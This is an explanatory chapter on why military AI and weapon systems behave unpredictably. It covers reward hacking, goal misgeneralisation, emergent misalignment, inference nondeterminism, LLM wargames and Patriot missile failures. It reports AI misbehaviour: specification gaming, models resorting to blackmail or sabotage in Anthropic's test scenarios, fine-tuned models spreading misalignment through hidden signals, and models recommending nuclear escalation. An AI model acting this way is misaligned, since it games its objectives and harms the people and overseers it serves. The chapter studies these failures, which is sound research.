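In reinforcement learning, people write the reward, which may leave out something they care about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking, also called specification gaming, as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task. One of its illustrations is a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

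Suppose the drone earns one point for each minute near the users, has 60 minutes of charge and needs 10 of them to fly home. Leaving in time earns 50 points, while staying until the charge runs out and it crashes earns 60. Training that raises the score will favour the crash, because the reward has no penalty for losing the drone. This is a small-scale example of Wiener's worry about winning on points.

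Researchers have collected many real cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gathers anecdotes from people who breed programs by repeated variation and selection, and Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published a catalogue in 2020 with dozens of examples from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. In a case OpenAI described in 2016, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored more points than human players without finishing the race. People sent in such cases because they were surprising, and nobody counted the training runs that went to plan. The catalogues therefore show what can happen, but not how often it does.

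A widely told story of specification gaming in a weapon was a thought experiment, according to the officer who told it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In the story, the drone killed its operator for withholding permission to attack. When training penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. News outlets reported this as a simulation the Air Force had run. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

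As a thought experiment, the story of the drone that kills its operator depends on details it leaves out. If the drone could fire only after receiving approval, killing the operator would not increase its reward. For the drone to learn the attack by trial and error, the programmers would have to let it fire unless told not to, include an operator it could hit in the simulator, and set no penalty for the operator's death. They could make all these mistakes, but the story is not evidence that anyone has.

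Other military examples are invented too. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) imagine that a system tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire goes on to attack building sites and fireworks. They conclude that such weapons cannot be reliably controlled, but scenarios can't establish that. Such scenarios are more useful as a list of things to try in a simulator.

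### A sound reward and the wrong goal

An agent, a program that learns to act, can also go wrong when the reward is exactly what the designers want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

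Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to encourage. They expect this to be more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent can do more in pursuit of the wrong goal. "Goal" here describes what the agent's behaviour appears to aim at and does not imply that the agent wants anything, so the result does not count against Samuel's view that machines have no will.

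In another of their games, a maze, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest required one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

The researchers chose these games so that two goals would coincide in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. This remedy, like photographing the lorry in the desert, works when somebody knows which two things to separate.

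Sometimes the training is ambiguous in a way people would not think of. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. A computer stores an image as separate grids of red, green and blue brightness. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. When the researchers removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, about half the agents favoured each, though many had no strong preference. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the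 training mazes.

They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single agent sees just one of many possible outcomes like these, and may never learn how unusual that agent's behavior is.

The behaviour of such agents still follows some patterns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents, most of them on one target object and then on another, and offered them pairs of objects outside their training. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back for testing, they could use these scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. They also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second,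 so the order of the stages could change the result. From these patterns they built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's choices well from its training history alone. The mazes are eight squares by eight and the objects differ only in shape and colour, so nobody knows whether a comparable model is possible for a drone.

### Side effects in language models

Armed forces also use language models, as in tools that advise commanders. Developers often fine-tune these models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning models on a narrow task, writing computer code with security holes, made them misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in four model families. The researchers asked each model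 eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. In every family, the grades fell after fine-tuning on insecure code.

The people who chose the code did not ask for harmful advice on other subjects. It is also hard to tell from a set of examples whether training on them will have this effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced the effect to internal patterns that also respond to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did.

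Training examples can affect a model's behaviour even when they look meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned one model on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though someone reading the numbers would have found nothing objectionable in them.

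Attempts at correction can also backfire. The 2026 paper *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on an internal pattern associated with misaligned behaviour. Deleting the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but pushing the model away from it during training raised the rate from about 24% to about 51%. Both methods sound like ways of removing bad behaviour, and it took an experiment to show which one worked.

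Other researchers have found regularities. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. The strongest evidence for predictability comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers in that field and in others, such as do-it-yourself. The two rates follow a formula:

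Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would give unsafe answers elsewhere about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the rate elsewhere would rise to 50%. α and β depended on the pair of fields, but for a given pair they were much the same across models and most training settings.

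To use the formula, engineers first have to fine-tune some models and measure both rates. They can then forecast a new model's rate elsewhere from its rate in the trained field. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on models left out of the fit, the forecasts typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers, and for 94% in a parallel test with flattery. Among the exceptions was a model whose unsafe answers spread from sports to medicine much less than the others' did. The formula forecasts how often a model will give unsafe answers, but not which answers will be unsafe.

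### How well developers can steer what a model learns

Developers study these effects because they want good behaviour to spread too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in invented scenarios where this would help them reach a goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

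They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. Although every example showed the right action, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. Conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma gave the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. As a final step in preparing these conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

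The researchers think the original fault was a gap in the training. Almost all of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of chat, but in the scenarios it could send emails and use other tools. They believe it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, which includes science fiction about dangerous machines. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more often when it was given a different name.

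These experiments show that developers can get much closer to the behaviour they intend, but that they had to find out how by trial. All the training examples demonstrated good behaviour, and nobody could have predicted the difference between 15% and 3% from the training code. Training on close copies of the test scenarios also improved results on a separate, broader assessment less than training on the advice conversations did.

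Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Anthropic found that the benefits of its own documents lasted through later training. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of similar training, on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Developers therefore cannot assume that these effects will last or carry over to new situations.

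### Whether data and seeds count as instructions

Someone who shares Marks's view can fairly object that mazes and chatbots are not weapons, and that researchers picked many of these tasks because they expected something to go wrong. A failure rate from a coin game can't be applied to a missile. Even Shaya's networks were research models trained on public data, not parts of a weapon. But the objection does not show that military systems are safer. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that recognisers trained on civilian images may do poorly in military use. The two-feature calculation also applies to any system, military or civilian, when two features always occur together in training but can occur separately in use.

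The more important reply is that data, training objectives and seeds also come from people, who took the photographs, wrote the reward, and chose the seed or the program that generated it. The weights follow from those inputs by arithmetic, so the machine has added nothing of its own, as Samuel argued about his checkers program.

This reply works for the causal sense of "determined", since none of the experiments found an output that lacked a cause in the program, the data, the seed or the surroundings. But it fails for the instruction sense, because a person who types seed 8 instead of seed 7 has not specified anything about lorries in the desert. If every input that affects the result counts as an instruction, then so does the weather on the day of the photographs, and a commander can't use "it only follows instructions" to predict what the system will do. The reply also fails for the intention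 sense, since the people who chose the inputs often wanted something else.

Knowing the seed makes the result predictable in the two-feature example. The starting weights add up to 0, so training raises each by exactly 0.5, and anyone who knows the starting desert weight can add 0.5 to get the lorry's score. Nobody knows a formula like that for a large network, so engineers who want the exact weights have to run the training. A record of the seed can help them repeat a run afterwards, which is useful to an investigator but comes too late to protect the lorry.

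Engineers could also remove chance from the starting weights by setting both to 0 every time. Training then ends at (0.5, 0.5), and the lorry in the desert and the tank on tarmac both score 0.5, exactly at the cut-off. The data still contain nothing that separates a barrel from a desert, and no choice of seed can change that. Somebody has to notice that barrels and deserts always appear together in the data, and then photograph a lorry in the desert.

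## Experiments that give one model the same input many times

When training ends, engineers can freeze the model's weights. Differences between training runs then stop mattering, because only one finished model is in use. An image recogniser like the one that mistook the lorry usually gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but language models, which armed forces have begun to use for advice, often don't.

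### How a language model picks its words

For every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next, a language model computes a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = e^(score / T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favor the tokens with the highest scores. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step engineers call sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

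Suppose a model advising an admiral has written "The fleet should", and only three words can come next. The model gives "hold" a score of 2, "withdraw" a score of 1 and "fire" a score of 0.

| Temperature | hold | withdraw | fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

The model recommends firing about once in 11 runs at temperature 1, a common default, and about once in 22,000 runs at 0.2. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token, which here is always "hold".

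Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed does not reliably make a model give the same output for the same input, because the scores it computes for possible next words can change slightly from one run to the next.

### Why the scores change

The result of an addition on a computer can depend on the order of the numbers. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. Writing 10^20 + 0.1 in full takes 22 digits and the computer keeps about 16, so the first calculation loses the 0.1 before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. In the September 2025 study *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the correct answer of 0.

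A language model computes its scores by adding up many products, often using 16-bit numbers that keep only about three significant digits, so rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. Suppose one order gives "hold" 7.13 and "withdraw" 7.12, and another gives "hold" 7.12 and "withdraw" 7.13. At temperature zero, the software picks "hold" in the first run and "withdraw" in the second. The model then continues from the chosen word, so one run might produce "hold its position while talks continue" and the other "withdraw to port at once".

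Fixing the seed has the same weakness, because a slight change in the probabilities can change which token the same random number selects. A tank recogniser has this weakness too, but only for images that score almost exactly at the cut-off.

Researchers at Thinking Machines traced the changing order to the way servers handle many users. To save time, a server processes requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the server's graphics chip divides up its sums. A more common explanation is that the chip's many parts work at once and finish in an unpredictable sequence. The researchers tested this by multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on one chip, and they got the same result to the last digit every time.

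If "machine state" includes the other requests in the batch, the server is deterministic, because the same set of requests always gives the same answers. But a user can't see or control the other requests. At a headquarters with its own server, those requests would come from other staff officers, and the load would probably vary most during a crisis.

### The same question a thousand times

The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

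How predictable this model is depends on what someone wants to predict. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the whole answer at most 7.8% of the time, but could have correctly predicted the wording of the birthplace 99.2% of the time. The two wordings the model used for the birthplace give the reader much the same fact.

When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new arithmetic was slower. On a smaller model, a test load that had taken 26 seconds took 55, and 42 after some improvements.

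LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this fix to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that when only one of eleven requests on a server needs a repeatable answer, all eleven slow down, and the server's output falls by 56%, from 931 tokens a second to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. Both papers propose methods that slow the server less. In *LLM-42*'s method, the server generates text in the usual fast way, then recomputes a stretch of it in a fixed order and goes back if a token doesn't match.

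They also measured how a single changed token affects the rest of an answer. They ran 350 requests on a small model one at a time, then again on a busy server, with answers of 512 tokens. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But once one token differed, the texts rarely matched again for more than a few tokens at a time.

Repeating a result also requires the same equipment. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, studied how outputs vary with hardware, software and numerical precision. To reduce this variation, they proposed storing weights as 16-bit numbers but calculating with 32-bit ones. An army that replaces its chips can therefore change its model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

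Engineers can remove this kind of variation if they accept the drawbacks. If they leave it in, an investigator who wants to reproduce a bad output needs to know what else the server was processing at the time.

### Repeated runs in simulated crises

It is harmless for a model to word Feynman's birthplace differently from one run to the next. Researchers have tested whether language models' decisions also change between runs by putting the models into wargames, simulations in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. Most of these experiments use a temperature of 1, so sampling accounts for far more of the variation than rounding does.

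Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models that are now obsolete. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 turns. On every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran every model ten times from each of three starting situations.

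In individual runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in these jumps. Feedback probably contributed, because each nation's actions became part of the next prompt for all eight nations. The averages were steadier, ranging across the three situations from 17.8 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5 and from 3.4 to 6.7 for Claude 2.0. From these results, a reader could confidently predict that GPT-3.5 would escalate more than Claude 2.0 over another ten runs, but not on which day of the next run it would escalate.

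The largest experiment of this kind used much newer models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of three options: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

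All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But all five answers agreed 99% of the time on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, because the models almost always advised against it.

Even a fairly consistent model can have an agreement rate of only 43%. If it gives its most common answer 85% of the time, the probability that it does so five times in a row is 0.85^5, or about 44%. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options on every run, so the inputs were not quite identical. This probably mattered little for escalation, where models chose each of the five positions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect. Still,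 an adviser that departs from its usual recommendation about one time in seven would be hard to rely on when the alternatives include a nuclear threat.

Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear recommendations were answers to prompts for which it recommended a non-nuclear option on other runs.

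### The effect of rewording a prompt

A real AI adviser would write in its own words, and such answers are harder to compare than multiple-choice ones. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a US president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt from each model, used a program to estimate how much each pair differed in meaning, and repeated this 20 times per model. A score of 0 means that two texts are identical, and a score near 1 means that they are unrelated. In trials on other texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

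At temperature 1, all five models scored well above what rephrasing alone would produce. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. The score doesn't measure how much such differences matter, and two lists of sensible precautions can be very different.

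To separate the effect of wording from that of chance, Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 versions of the prompt that meant the same thing. The answers still differed in meaning, about as much as answers to one unchanged prompt at a temperature of 0.2, though GPT-4's differed less. Sampling at the usual temperature of 1 therefore caused more variation than rewording did. The abstract makes the effect of rewording seem larger because it relies on prompts that also changed the crisis, the country or the model's role. Most models' answers to those prompts varied about as much as their answers to one prompt at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8.

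An engineer can change a setting to remove the variation caused by sampling, but this does not work for variation caused by wording, because two officers describing the same crisis will not write the same prompt.

Some changes to a prompt should change the answer. Jensen and colleagues found that the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in national policy. Some prompts also included extra sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These sentences raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. The increases are harder to justify than the difference between countries, because the options already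 included nuclear use.

### Repeatable systems and predictable systems

If an army ran its AI adviser with repeatable arithmetic and a temperature of zero, the adviser would give the same answer to the same prompt every time. The army would then know the answer to every prompt it had already tried, but not to the new prompts that the next crisis will bring. If an officer writes "vessel" instead of "ship" and this changes the outcome of a near-tie, the adviser will make a different recommendation, and will repeat it whenever anyone enters that wording. Errors will repeat in the same way, so if fifty headquarters send the same prompt to the same model and the advice is bad, all fifty will get the same bad advice.

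A randomised system can be predictable in a way that this one isn't. At temperature 1, the model that advises the admiral recommends firing 9% of the time. In 1,000 runs, the expected number of recommendations to fire is 90, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about 9. An engineer can forecast with about 95% confidence that the count will fall between 72 and 108, but can't predict whether the next run will produce a recommendation to fire. The rule 4x(1 − x) also had predictable frequencies and unpredictable single steps, though it didn't involve chance.

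An officer who asks such a model once sees only one of the answers it might give. Asking twenty times would show whether the recommendation is stable, and researchers have used disagreement between answers as a warning that a model may be making things up. But Gemini's nuclear recommendations were consistent, which is a reason not to treat agreement as proof that the advice is good.

Frequencies measured in one set of conditions also predict a model's behaviour only in similar conditions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline. It lost all four of those it played against the other models, and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games and reached that level in all eight.

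The models had to make such estimates themselves, forecasting their opponent's next action on every turn. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It had noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and forecast no more than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won the game.

Payne varied the scenarios instead of repeating one many times, so the 21 games can't show how much of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour was due to chance. The change was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

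Three times in the games, a player's move ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. Someone who had predicted GPT-5.2's decision perfectly would still have been wrong about the war, which illustrates the ICRC's distinction between knowing the process and knowing the outcome.

### Whether the simulations resemble military use

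Supporters of military language models can object that none of this describes a system an armed force would use. The models were ordinary commercial ones, without military training, access to doctrine or restrictions on what they may recommend. No staff checked their advice. The multiple-choice format also left out reasonable answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of prompts and reran them, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

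The rate of nuclear recommendations in these experiments is weak evidence of the rate in a system with different training and instructions. Rivera and colleagues provide some evidence of how much training can matter. GPT-4 took no nuclear action in any of its 30 simulations. An earlier version, without training in safety or in following instructions, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time.

But safeguards of this kind change how often something happens without ruling it out. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) say in *Human vs. Machine* that further training on classified military data would shift a model's preferences but not guarantee its behaviour. GPT-5.2 had extensive safety training, yet it showed much less restraint when given a deadline. A military server that samples its answers or groups requests into batches will also give varying answers, just as a civilian one would, unless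 its engineers prevent it.

Staff procedures are a better protection, because officers can reject a strange recommendation before anyone acts on it. But they can do this only if they notice that it is strange, which is harder when they see one fluent answer and none of the others the model might have given. Procedures can also change what a model recommends. Lamparth and colleagues found that models made more aggressive decisions when they first wrote out a discussion between team members than when they decided directly. A simulated discussion is a poor substitute for a real staff, but the result suggests that engineers should test a model together with the procedure around it. Jensen and colleagues likewise recommend testing each complete system, with its own instructions, documents and tools.

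### How much human experts vary

Human advisers disagree too, so variation alone doesn't make a model worse than the people it would assist. In the best available comparison, Lamparth and colleagues again, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a two-move crisis between the United States and China, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. The models chose many of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did: 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

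Among human expert teams that de-escalated on the first move, about 65% were aggressive on the second, compared with 73% of the teams simulated by GPT-4, 85% by GPT-3.5 and 86% by GPT-4o. Always guessing "aggressive" would therefore have been right more often for the simulated teams than for the human ones, so on this measure the models were no more erratic than the experts. The samples were small, and the difference between the experts and GPT-4 could easily be chance.

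However, the measure compares different kinds of variation. The 48 teams consisted of different people and each played once, so their results show how much experts disagree with one another, while repeated runs show how much one model's answers vary. For a direct comparison, researchers would have to give the same team the same crisis several times, but the players would remember their earlier answers.

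Human advisers also differ for reasons that a commander may know about and might use to predict their advice, such as temperament. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly. Knowing which characters these models were playing would not have helped a commander predict their advice.

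## What weapons in service have done that nobody intended

Researchers can repeat a wargame or retrain a maze agent as often as they like, but investigators in war usually have one failure to study and must work backwards from the wreckage and whatever data survived. They know most about coded systems, which armed forces have used for decades. Marks's position is strongest for these systems, because people wrote the rules they followed.

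### The clock in the Patriot computer

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and uses a computer to direct interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the computer handled time.

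After the radar first detects a possible Scud, the software uses the object's velocity and the time of detection to calculate where a Scud would appear next. It then processes only signals from the range gate, an area around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the software confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the software had to multiply it by 0.1, which a binary computer cannot store exactly, just as no finite row of decimals equals a third. The registers, where the computer held numbers while it worked on them, were 24 bits long. GAO's figures match a format in which one bit holds the sign and 23 hold the fraction, so that every stored number is a multiple of 1/2^23, or 1/8,388,608. One tenth is 838,860.8 of these units. The computer cut off the last 0.8, which made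 each tenth of a second too short by

0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. After 100 hours, it had reached 0.3433 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
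| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The times and distances come from GAO. The percentages are scaled up from a measurement by Israeli crews, who found a 20% shift after eight hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, which takes about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so the Scud was far outside the area its software was examining.

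The prediction depends on the time between two detections, so a slow clock need not matter if both times contain almost the same error, because subtracting one from the other removes it. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that the errors did not cancel because programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock's count but had not put it everywhere the old conversion occurred. The software therefore subtracted a time with the error from a time without it, and so the partial improvement helped to cause the failure.

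The Army was also using the Patriot in conditions its designers had not planned for. They had built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in place for days and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. Engineers usually discuss this kind of change, called distribution shift, with learned systems, but here it exposed a fault in hand-written code that had done little harm before.

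The error grew by the same amount every hour, unlike the errors in the rule 4x(1 − x), which double at each step, so anyone with the Israeli measurement could have worked out when the system would fail. The Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received that measurement on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They confirmed the fault and released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not calculate how long a battery could run before it lost its targets.

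On 21 February the office warned users that very long run times could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials told GAO that they had not expected anyone to run a battery long enough to lose a Scud. Rebooting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army needed time to arrange transport in a war zone.

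The rules people had written completely determined the failure, and the Project Office could have predicted it with one line of arithmetic. The crew at Dhahran had neither the measurement nor a definition of "very long". GAO explains why the battery did not engage the Scud, but engaging it might not have prevented the deaths, since analysts have disputed how many Scuds the Patriots stopped in 1991.

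### Rules that fitted too much

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March, one hit a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two, and on 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

According to a UK Ministry of Defence accident summary, the crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew followed the rules for self-defence.

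A British minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). The minister listed the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the breadth of the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile among the contributory factors. According to a passage from the board of inquiry, copied into the pilots' forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent to its base.

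This was the same kind of mistake as the coded recogniser's rule that any long vehicle off the road is a tank. A rule written to catch missiles also matched a jet coming in to land. The code, the failed equipment and the way the Army used the system all contributed. Investigators could name the faulty criteria, and engineers could narrow them, because people had written them down.

The Army also had warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, found that a series of earlier operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Patriot branch taught its soldiers to react quickly and trust the system without question. The crew that fired on the Tornado could have stopped the launch, but they had less than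 ten seconds to decide, and their training discouraged them from overriding the system.

Hawley's team watched the Army test a new version of the software, designed partly to prevent such incidents, but conditions like those of 2003 still came up often, with similar results. Hawley blames much of this on the training, which still consisted largely of drills.

The Patriot record of 2003 is unusual because it includes figures for what went right. American batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, which means the batteries shot down one friendly flight in about 20,000. The board added that some 60 batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million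 observations, the chance of a mistaken shot at each one was one in a million.

All three rates describe the same two accidents. The first is much higher because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the shots. A supplier could quote one in a million and a critic 18%, both truthfully, but a pilot would want to know the rate per flight. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which would suit a heavy missile attack, did not suit these conditions.

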